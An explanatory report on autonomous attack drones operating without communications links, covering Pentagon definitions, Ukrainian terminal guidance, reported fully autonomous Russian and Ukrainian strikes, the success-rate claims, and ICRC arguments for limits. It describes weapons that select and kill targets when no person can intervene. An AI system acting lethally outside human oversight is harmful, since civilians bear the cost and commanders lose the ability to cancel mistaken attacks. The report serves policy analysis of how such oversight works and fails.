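# Autonomous drones and edge AI under degraded communications: oversight, software updates and accountability

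## What a drone loses when its communications fail

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, that people operate from a distance. Most drones depend on a radio connection to their operator, which often fails because an enemy jams it with radio noise, a hill blocks it, or the drone flies too far away. A small drone that lost its operator used to crash or drift off course. Many now carry software that can keep steering without a connection, and a few can keep looking for something to attack. Armed forces want such drones because jamming does not stop them. But operating without a connection also makes them hard to govern, since the people responsible may be unable to intervene, correct faulty software, or find out afterwards what happened.

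In this report, the *link* is the data connection between a device and its operator or headquarters, and *edge AI* is AI that runs on the device itself rather than on a remote server. A drone that sent its video to a remote server for analysis would lose that analysis if the link failed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). It found that developers were training small models on small datasets so that the software could run on cheap chips with little computing power. A speaker at a CSIS event, *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, described the hardware as a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, that soldiers attach to an ordinary FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft that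 a pilot flies by watching its camera feed.

### How a link fails

Civil and military drones communicate with their operators in the same basic way. The operator's control unit, often a handheld controller, sends commands to the aircraft, and the aircraft sends back images, video and telemetry such as its location and heading. *Autonomous Aerial Drones Connecting Public Safety*, by Sheh, Harriss and Geappen, describes this arrangement for police and fire services. Satellite navigation reaches the drone as a separate signal, which engineers do not usually count as part of its communications.

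In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that military drones need a communications link to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire, and that electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut it. The link often fails late in an attack because a drone diving at a target on the ground drops out of its operator's line of sight, just as the last chance to call it off approaches. Over flat ground, the horizon is about 36 kilometres away from a height of 100 metres but only about 11 kilometres away from a height of 10 metres, and trees and buildings shorten the view further.

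Hostile interference is either *jamming*, which drowns a radio signal in noise, or *spoofing*, which replaces it with a false one. Spoofing most often targets satellite navigation, and it can affect a drone whose communications link works perfectly. The drone then computes a wrong position and may leave an area it was ordered to stay in without its software registering a breach. Wilson and Donnelly explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare* (2026) that some drones avoid relying on satellite navigation by comparing camera images with landmarks.

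Links also fail with no enemy present. According to Sheh and colleagues, public-safety drones in the United States have no dedicated radio spectrum and mostly share unlicensed bands with other users, so their links can become congested at crowded scenes. A disaster may also destroy the mobile-phone masts that newer models rely on. Operators sometimes give up the link on purpose, because transmissions can give away a drone or its crew and outsiders can intercept them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* drew on a Ukrainian drone's own video feed, which the Russian side had intercepted. Radio silence protects the mission but affects oversight in the same way as jamming.

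Engineers have found ways to maintain a drone's communications link, but none guarantees it. Some drones carry relay equipment for others. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to radio jamming, though War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, noted that countermeasures to the cable were already in development.

The term *degraded communications* covers all these conditions, in which a link is slow, intermittent, one-way or lost for any reason. Oversight depends more on what the operator can still do than on why the link degraded.

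With a slow link, the operator can still give any command but must rely on old information. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres each second. If its video takes two seconds to arrive and a command takes two seconds to return, an order to break off reaches the drone some 110 metres beyond the point where the camera took the picture, even before counting the operator's thinking time. A link can also fail in only one direction. If only the video survives, the operator can watch a mistake unfold but cannot stop it. An operator left with only the command channel can order the drone to abort, but has no picture on which to base the order and no sign that the drone carried it out. Jamming can easily leave the operator with only video, because noise affects receivers, so interference near the drone may block incoming commands while outgoing video still gets through.

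Once the link is lost altogether, the operator can no longer intervene. The drone's next actions depend on choices people made earlier, including its *lost-link behaviour*, the programmed response to a failed link, such as returning, loitering, landing or continuing.

### What the link carries

When a drone's communications link fails, people can no longer send commands to approve or call off an attack or to redirect the drone. They also cannot send it software and data updates, or receive its reports of what its sensors recorded and what its software did.

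Losing the command channel makes a drone hard to oversee. For example, a commander may learn that a family has walked into the target area but have no way to send that information to the drone.

A drone that loses contact also stops receiving software updates. CSIS found that recognition models need continuous new data from the field, because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. A drone out of contact keeps the software it left with, including any faults its makers have since found. This is a serious problem for drones held by a unit that headquarters cannot reach for weeks, or for a vehicle that stays out for days. It hardly affects a cheap attack drone during a flight of a quarter of an hour, since the crew can load new software before launch. Before the US military fields an autonomous weapon, the U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon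 systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to verify that its makers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming is of little use if the correction cannot reach the device.

Without the reports, it is harder to attribute a drone's actions, that is, to establish what it did and trace that to someone's decision. A dispute from Libya shows how long the doubt can last. In 2021 a United Nations report described forces in Libya using the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, to engage convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to any operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, which its manufacturer, STM, disputes, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). STM says a human operator performs the drone's precision strikes from beginning to end. A record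 of what the software did on those flights would be the obvious way to settle the dispute.

These problems can arise separately. A drone that is jammed on its approach but still hits its target may leave an excellent record if another aircraft filmed it, and a drone under perfect control may store nothing.

Unarmed vehicles face these problems too. Radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so an undersea vehicle is out of contact for most of its working life. Sound is the usual substitute, but it carries data slowly and in small amounts. A delivery drone flying far from its control room depends on mobile coverage that varies from street to street. Staff in distant control centres already use the mobile network to fly some police drones, which launch from rooftop pods. A driverless car may lose its connection in a tunnel just when its software needs advice from a remote assistant. These vehicles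 differ in how safely they can stop. A car can pull over, though it may block the road, while an aircraft has to land before its battery runs out.

### Where a human decides in a strike

A drone strike has seven steps: searching an area, detecting an object, identifying it, approving an attack, steering the approach, hitting the target, and assessing the result. How much losing the communications link matters depends on which of these steps still need a person at that point.

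| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Drone that selects its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Pilot flies and watches the video | Pilot flies, sometimes with navigation software | Software searches an area that people chose |
| Detect | Crew notices an object | Crew notices it, or software highlights it | Software |
| Identify | **Human decides** | **Human decides** | Software |
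| Approve | **Human decides** | **Human decides** and locks the software on | No separate decision; **humans decided** on the mission before launch |
| Approach | Pilot steers and can abort | Software steers; pilot can abort while the link works | Software steers; a supervisor can abort if there is a link |
| Hit | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Assess | People watch the video | People watch, if video still arrives or another drone is filming | People learn of it only if data or another observer reaches them |

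Remotely piloted drones need the most people to operate. CSIS counts three to six people on a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission with a single FPV drone: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. If the link fails at any step before the drone hits its target, the mission normally fails. This is wasteful, but it rarely results in an attack that nobody chose.

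*Terminal guidance* is onboard software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, usually one that a human has chosen. In a December 2025 article for the *New York Times Magazine*, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, C. J. Chivers describes watching Ukrainian soldiers use it to attack a building. Russian jammers had stopped earlier attempts. This time a pilot called Lipa used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Lipa trained one of its cameras on the eastern side of the building, and his colleague Bober checked the image against a digital map and agreed that this was the target. Lipa locked on and flipped a switch. The drone lost its signal on the way down, after Lipa and Bober had identified and approved the target, and carried on, adjusting its own heading and speed. A second drone filmed the hit, but Chivers' account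 leaves it unclear whether the strike harmed any soldiers.

A communications link is still useful after a drone has locked on to its target. With the Ukrainian LITAVR, a drone that intercepts other drones, the pilot confirms the target by eye and presses a button, and the drone then steers itself to the target. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* (2026) reports that the pilot can still control the thrust and detonate the drone remotely. This lets the pilot end the attack early, unless the link is jammed.

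This kind of software follows an object's image but does not determine whether the object is a proper target. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine vision could home in on a target after losing contact but still relied on people to tell one target from another. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard made the same distinction in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, describing "task-level autonomy" in tracking, navigation and guidance.

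Drones that select their own targets have since been reported in use. On July 6, 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. An experimental AI system had guided it entirely, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by the news site Meduza (2026). Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first people Russia has killed with no human in the loop. These reports supersede the statement in CSIS's paper, from earlier that summer, that nobody had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". The paper was not quite consistent on this, since its recommendations describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Such loose use of terms is common, which is one reason the formal definitions matter.

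### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The most widely used definitions come from the Pentagon's directive. Once someone has switched it on, an *autonomous weapon system* can choose targets and attack them with no more input from its operator. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the definitions here follow the 2023 wording.

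Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on who picks the target, however sophisticated its software is. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank those the operator has selected, time its shot and steer itself to impact, as long as an operator decides what to attack. The definition does not require a working link at impact. The U.S. Department of Defense places "fire and forget" missiles in this category, although nobody may be able to recall one after launch. The Bumblebee attack also fits the definition.

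Public debate more often refers to a decision "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches the phrases to the Pentagon's categories. A human is *in the loop* of a semi-autonomous weapon, because it attacks only what a person has selected. A human is *on the loop* when the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system and counts it as a kind of autonomous weapon. A human is *out of the loop* when the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself and no one can intervene.

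Losing the link affects these arrangements very unequally. A person in the loop may have completed their essential task before the link fails. A person on the loop can only watch and intervene, and both require the link. An operator-supervised weapon that loses contact therefore operates with the human out of the loop until contact returns, although its formal category stays the same because it is based on the weapon's design.

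The category also depends on how soldiers use a weapon. Anduril, an American manufacturer, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can run a whole mission by themselves. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which, as Just Security observes, puts a human in the loop. An observer could not tell from the hardware whether the operator was in the loop or on it. Weapons that select their own targets have existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and attacks radar transmitters and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

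The hardest phrase to interpret in the definitions is "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. The 2023 text excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank, so a drone that an operator sends to destroy whatever tanks it finds is autonomous under US policy, however carefully the operator chose the area. Just Security nevertheless treats it as an open question whether a broad description such as "any armored vehicle" could qualify. The text does leave open how tightly people must define a group, and what happens to their selection if the group changes afterwards.

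### One kilometre and twenty kilometres

Much depends on when the link fails. For example, a drone may be flying at 100 km/h towards a target that a person has chosen. It has 36 seconds of flight left if it loses its link 1 kilometre from the target, but 12 minutes if it loses the link 20 kilometres away.

In 36 seconds, a person walking at 5 km/h covers 50 metres and a lorry travelling at 50 km/h covers 500 metres. In 12 minutes, the person covers 1 kilometre and the lorry covers 10. If nobody knows which way the target went, the area that might contain it grows with the square of the time, so it is 400 times larger after 12 minutes than after 36 seconds. A building doesn't move, but different people may be inside it after 12 minutes.

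The near case is close to present practice. CSIS found that by early 2025 automatic recognition worked at about 1 kilometre on average in combat, and at up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. Another Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, takes over for only the last 400 to 500 metres, according to a *Le Monde* report cited by RBC-Ukraine. At the example's speed, the drone covers that distance in less than 20 seconds. At such distances the camera already has the chosen object in view when the link fails, and the software only has to keep tracking it.

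At 20 kilometres, the target is far outside the range of those lock-on systems, so the drone must fly to the area and find it again. Its software has to judge whether the lorry in front of the camera is the one the operator meant. Drones that make this kind of choice already fly deep behind Russian lines. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 investigation reprinted by Modern Ghana, reports that nine of 13 videos of strikes by a drone called the Hornet showed attacks more than 80 kilometres beyond the front. In it, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says the Hornet can recognise a Russian truck or armoured vehicle and select its target with no connection to a pilot.

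A drone may need only navigation to find a fixed target, such as a bridge, again. A moving target is harder to fit into the Pentagon's categories. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, and if the drones go on to hunt single tanks nearby, their software is deciding which tanks belonged to that formation.

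## The case for letting the machine finish what a human approved

The commander in that hypothetical approved an attack and then lost the power to change it. Supporters of onboard autonomy regard this as normal in war. They argue that a person can judge whether an attack is right before the drone takes off or while it still has its link, and that the drone can then carry out the decision alone. US defence officials, Ukrainian commanders and drone makers, and officers who write about military doctrine have made versions of this argument. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive in 2023, sets it out most fully in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

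### From the jammed link to the commander's order

A drone's radio link is often its easiest part to attack. CSIS found that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that have a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses that distance in seven to eleven seconds, which is long enough for a pilot who has lost the video feed to miss the target. Software that locks onto the target from outside the jammed area can keep guiding the drone through it. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, says that Ukraine's own jamming often disrupts Ukrainian drones.

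Supporters argue that the alternative to an autonomous drone is seldom a carefully supervised strike. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* reports that a piloted drone will "crash uselessly into the countryside" if jamming cuts the control signal or the pilot's hands are shaking. An armed drone that crashes in an unplanned location is dangerous, and the crew has to expose itself again to make another attempt. Ukraine also has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and the officers CSIS interviewed described taking their soldiers out of direct combat as their central aim. The software helps even without jamming, because signals can lag by two to three seconds, too long for a pilot to follow a fast vehicle by hand.

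Armed forces have also accepted for decades that some weapons finish an attack unaided. Horowitz points to the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person can track. Horowitz also imagines an air-to-air missile with AI-enabled targeting, used where no communications work. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, its software searches for a target, and nobody can call it back. He argues that this missile differs from today's radar-guided missiles only in its smarter seeker, the sensor that finds the target.

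Horowitz would stop describing humans as "in" or "on" the loop, because those terms imply continuous supervision that even conventional weapons lack. An artillery shell, for example, cannot be recalled once fired. If he is right, the human decision is the order to attack, and the strike remains the decision of the commander who gave that order, even after the link fails. Whether a court could hold the commander responsible is a separate question. US policy calls for *appropriate levels of human judgment* over the use of force, which does not require a human to approve each engagement. American officials have opposed the rival standard of *meaningful human control*, which many states and campaigners favour and under which people must keep real control over each use of force. Horowitz says many precision-guided weapons already in service would not meet that standard.

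Horowitz's precedents cover a narrower range of situations than his conclusion. A Phalanx fires at objects approaching a warship, with its operator on board. An air-to-air missile searches a patch of sky that contains little except aircraft, and its flight is short, so the situation the commander approved has little time to change. Horowitz partly accepts this. As a rule of thumb, he considers autonomous weapons easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. He expects that an autonomous tank would need substantial human oversight and a restricted set of missions, and he finds it harder to imagine software reliably judging whether a person is a combatant. His argument is therefore strongest for ships, aircraft and incoming missiles, whereas most attack drones in Ukraine target vehicles, trenches and people on the ground.

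### Commander's intent

Another military precedent for acting out of contact is the doctrine of commander's intent. A commander tells subordinates what an operation should achieve and which key tasks they must carry out. If the radio fails or the plan collapses, they decide for themselves how to achieve that result. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the US Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes giving drones a version of this doctrine.

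In his worked example, a ground unit has to find certain enemy weapons so that artillery can destroy them. Before launch, soldiers load each drone with a list of those weapons, ranked by importance, and the areas where they expect to find them. When jamming soon cuts the drones off, each one reverts to its preset tasks, visits the areas in turn, and checks the objects in its video against the list. When it finds a match, it estimates the coordinates and flies back towards the place where it lost contact until it can transmit them. Other units can then attack.

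Corbett's analogy to commander's intent lends less support to an unsupervised strike than the name suggests. His drone has to regain its link before anyone fires, and he treats lethal force without explicit human approval as still under debate, especially where civilians live. The analogy also leaves out much of what makes intent useful. Commanders explain their purpose so that soldiers can notice when the listed tasks no longer serve it, perhaps because the enemy has left or the trucks on the road are carrying refugees. Corbett concentrates on the key tasks because they are the easiest part to translate into machine instructions. But a drone that falls back on a task list is following a fixed order, and armies adopted commander's intent because fixed orders fail when circumstances change.

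### What the Ukrainian success rates measure

The best-known evidence for the military case is Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS paper, which reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Most of these drones had terminal guidance, which took over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense, which interviewed her.

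The reported success rates are consistent with the reported number of drones used per target. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of drones per hit is 1 divided by the success rate, which gives five to ten drones at 10–20% and fewer than two at 70–80%. Bondar reports that crews needed eight or nine drones per target without the software and one or two with it. However, both sets of figures appear to come from the same interviews, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

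Bondar writes that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed that the success rates were correct. She cites no strike logs, gives no sample size and does not define success. Some of her interviewees sell the technology, and experience with it was limited. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it contracted that year, although Bondar told Breaking Defense that the real total might be much higher. If units saved these drones for good weather or for large and easy targets, the comparison would exaggerate what the software adds.

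The gain depends on the pilot, too. According to CSIS, highly skilled operators succeed 30–50% of the time by hand, so the software would roughly double their success rate, while a typical crew's rate would rise at least 3.5-fold. Much of the benefit is that ordinary soldiers, with between half an hour and a day of training, can now do what only good pilots could do before.

These rates measure roughly how often drones reached their targets, not whether the targets were lawful or correct. Operators expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", so the drone will probably strike the tank or trench but may miss its most vulnerable point. A drone that hit a van full of civilians would still count as a success. If crews misidentify one target in 20, with or without the software, the proportion of mistakes stays the same, but each mistaken order becomes much more likely to succeed as the hit rate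 rises. At a 15% success rate, 100 drones produce 15 hits, of which fewer than one on average is on a wrongly chosen target. At 75%, they produce 75 hits, of which nearly four are on wrongly chosen targets.

Better guidance may also spare bystanders by making drones miss less often. To judge whether the strikes were lawful, an investigator would need to know who was at the point of impact, what the crew knew about them, and whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military gain. The rates also don't measure how well a drone would find its own target, since a pilot had already found the target for these drones.

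### Deployment since 2025

Bondar estimated in early 2025 that Kyiv wanted at least half the drones it bought that year to have AI guidance. Breaking Defense predicted that this would bring a twelve-fold increase in killing power. The CSIS rates imply an increase closer to threefold, with hits among 2 million drones rising from about 300,000 to about 900,000.

The technology spread quickly. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and to 2026 on fixed-wing "middle strike" drones, which can fly up to about 240 kilometres beyond the contested front. In spring 2026, middle-strike drones began attacking Russian supply convoys relentlessly. Axe recalls Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who left a Ukrainian drone team disillusioned in early 2025, partly because jamming so often defeated its aircraft. Axe thinks AI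 guidance has since largely solved that problem. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("The development can no longer be stopped", 2026) also explains why jamming may be losing its effect.

Drones that intercept other drones come closest to Horowitz's clean battlefield, because they attack machines in open sky. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that AI-assisted Ukrainian interceptors have success rates as high as 95% and account for nearly 30% of aerial kills.

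Software that recognises people is further from finishing what a human approved. The Ukrainian company ZIR told CSIS that its module could identify infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, described a much starker test, which he said had taken place two years earlier. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported his account, and Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) retells it in detail. A military unit near Bakhmut programmed ten quadcopters to fly 3 to 5 kilometres towards the front over about ten minutes. The drones then entered what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets and attacked them. They had no link and sent back no video. Afterwards the unit flew piloted drones over the area and found that a few soldiers and a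 truck had been hit.

The evidence for this test is thin. Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but was not there, no recording shows the attacks, and the unit inferred from the aftermath that its drones had caused the deaths. He also said Ukraine had never put the system into wider use. If his account is accurate, the test is a difficult case for the argument from prior approval. People chose the place and time and decided to attack, so a commander did authorise the use of force. But they had approved the destruction of whatever the software found there, without knowing what that would be.

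Russia seems to have gone further in regular use. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that it has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software but no equipment through which an operator could control the drone. The drones fly in groups and apparently use visual markings to coordinate. Bondar adds that Russia has kept developing their use despite civilian casualties. Her evidence comes from public sources, including more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and from interviews with Ukrainian personnel. The lack of control equipment is good evidence that nobody could intervene during the flight, but it doesn't show what targets people had specified beforehand. Investigators may have better evidence of that from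 the July strike in Zaporizhzhia. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that they recovered an Nvidia computer module from the wreckage, with its object-recognition software unencrypted and still readable.

The United States is reorganising its forces around such weapons. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, intended to speed the adoption of drones and robots across all the armed services. He said Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command does not exist yet. A November 30 memo sets deadlines of January 7, 2027 for nominating a commander and October 1, 2027 for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).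 Hegseth's team wants Congress to pass the necessary legislation, but according to the memo he can delegate existing authorities if it does not. The command's approved mission, to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces quickly and at scale, does not mention human judgment, which the Pentagon's directive covers.

### What Ukraine declares and what its forces do

Ukraine says that people make the final decision. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify the target in the final stages. A deputy defence minister took the same view in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI research centre, told AP (2026) that the aim was efficiency and that it was "not about reaching 100% autonomy".

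The exact rule is less clear. According to the same UNITED24 article, Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons, and in 2025 CSIS found no legal definition of them there. Defence-company sources in the New Scientist story described a ban on using AI in the final stage of an attack. Taken literally, that would outlaw the terminal guidance Ukraine uses every day, so the rule more plausibly requires a human to verify the target.

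Most reported practice fits that reading. Ukrainian soldiers interviewed for Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* in October 2026 said that people still decided whether to attack, even when a drone could find and track a target itself. The 2024 test clearly does not fit, although the current rules may be newer than the test. The Hornet is less certain. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article, says that Hornets struck supply routes around Mariupol "without human intervention". Axe uses a picture of a Hornet to illustrate drones whose software takes over steering when the operator loses contact. Both descriptions could be true of different flights, and a video of a burning lorry cannot show whether a person had selected it.

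Even when a person confirms the target, the confirmation may involve little judgment. Radio Svoboda's October 2026 report by Martyshchenko, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), quotes someone praising software that spots a target from a kilometre away when the user may not see it at all. A pilot who cannot see the target is approving a square on a screen. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI, and so called the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". His criticism goes too far for a crew like Lipa and Bober, the Bumblebee team, who chose their building themselves, but it is fair for a crew that accepts whatever the software highlights.

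### How long the drone flies alone

Critics object that each success encourages longer unsupervised operation. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will eliminate human targeting. Manufacturers' plans partly support her concern. Yaroslav Azhnyuk's company, The Fourth Law, told CSIS that terminal guidance was the first of five stages. The next two are automatic bomb release and automatic targeting. Once they work together, the company hopes a pilot will only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. The last two stages are navigation without satellites and automatic take-off and landing.

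Several of the remaining human checks also look provisional. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step, though Small Wars Journal (2026) adds "For now." He says the Ukrainian authorities are discussing whether to relax the rules with companies. A developer told the BBC that his system had no automatic firing option because of the risk of hitting friendly troops, but that "we can enable it" after more experience. In Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026), Tsvok expects AI systems to merge into a single network overseeing the battlefield, leading to a "war of operating systems" within three to five years.

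Supporters reply that commanders can decide how far a drone goes alone. They can allow it to finish an attack only if a pilot locked on to the target within the last kilometre, and have it abort if the link fails before then. Corbett suggests giving drones specific, close-ended tasks. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting module that CSIS describes, shows that a long flight without contact need not include a decision about whom to attack. Its pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through jamming. The pilot then looks for a target and locks on. A drone that flies 20 kilometres unsupervised in this mode leaves more of the decision to a person than one that spends its last kilometre searching for a target itself. The reply is therefore sound if commanders limit what the drone may decide as well as how far it may fly.

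It is less convincing about whether they will keep those limits. A commander who holds back gives up strikes, and perhaps loses soldiers, while an enemy with fewer scruples does not. Fear of killing one's own side does encourage some restraint. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee says that Ukraine kept human confirmation more for safety than for ethics, after software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the error concluded that they could not delegate such decisions to a machine. The BBC's developer was cautious for the same reason. This fear matters near the front, where the armies are close together. It is much weaker 80 or 200 kilometres behind enemy lines, where a drone is unlikely to meet friendly soldiers but may well meet civilians.

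## The case for a continuing human role or fixed limits on use

Many governments and humanitarian organisations want a treaty to protect civilians, rather than relying on commanders' restraint. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, has urged states since 2015 to agree limits on autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2022) objects that these weapons replace human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes".

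Part of the objection, as the ICRC (2019) argued, is that the consequences of using an autonomous weapon are unpredictable because the user is unsure which target it will strike, when and where. The unit that reportedly sent out ten drones near Bakhmut did not know whom the drones would find, unlike Lipa and Bober, the Bumblebee crew, who knew which building they were attacking.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon that nobody meaningfully controls. Human Rights Watch says in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield make a treaty urgent. According to the legal news site Jurist, governments that want a treaty add that the laws of war were written for human decisions. At a preparatory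 meeting in September 2026, Austria's delegate warned that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). The ICRC (2026) also argues that clear rules would help manufacturers avoid costly redesigns.

### Duties that continue after launch

The humanitarian case starts from duties that already bind armed forces, most of them set out in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precautions*, set out in Article 57, require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to choose weapons and tactics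 that minimize civilian harm. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special legal protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the ICRC considers these duties binding on every state as customary law.

A lost link most directly affects the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. For example, suppose a drone is flying towards a bus carrying soldiers. Before it arrives, the soldiers get off and civilians get on. To stop the attack, someone has to notice the change, understand what it means, and get an order to the drone in time. With a working link, the crew of a second drone watching the bus could raise the alarm. But if the attacking drone can no longer receive commands, an order to abort cannot reach it.

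Onboard software could take over part of this duty, for instance by breaking off an attack when it recognises a red cross emblem. But judging proportionality means weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and a drone usually has little information about the advantage. For example, destroying a bridge may be vital on the morning of an enemy advance but pointless by evening, even though the bridge looks the same to the drone's camera.

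This does not make every attack by an unreachable drone illegal. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and the ICRC's statement of the customary rule requires only that each side do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack. One reply to the shell comparison is that a shell usually lands within a minute or two, before much can change, whereas a drone may fly alone for far longer. Another is that a commander who expects jamming has chosen a weapon they may be unable to stop, and Article 57 also governs the choice of weapon. If so, a commander who will be less able to stop an attack must be more certain before launch that it will not need stopping. Lawyers disagree about how long that certainty can last.

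### Intervening during the attack and limiting it in advance

Treaty supporters demand that a person be able to intervene during an attack, and that people restrict beforehand what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. People often treat these demands as one, partly because "meaningful human control" can refer to either. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, asked governments whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control before that.

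An operator who can intervene can still cancel an attack. The ICRC noted that civilian industry standards already set strict requirements for human supervision, intervention and deactivation, or for a fail-safe, in industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars. An operator can't intervene once a weapon loses its communications link, so a strict requirement for human intervention would oblige the weapon to break off its attack whenever it lost contact.

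The ICRC's recommendations rely more on restrictions that people can set in advance. They would ban autonomous weapons whose workings and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those designed or used to target people directly. They would restrict all other autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area, scale and situation, and permit them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

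The ICRC (2026) also lists human supervision and timely intervention, but it adds the alternative "or, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralization". A drone can disable itself after a set time without receiving a signal. In a separate submission to the UN secretary-general, the ICRC said that the principle of human control should guide a treaty even if the treaty did not explicitly require it.

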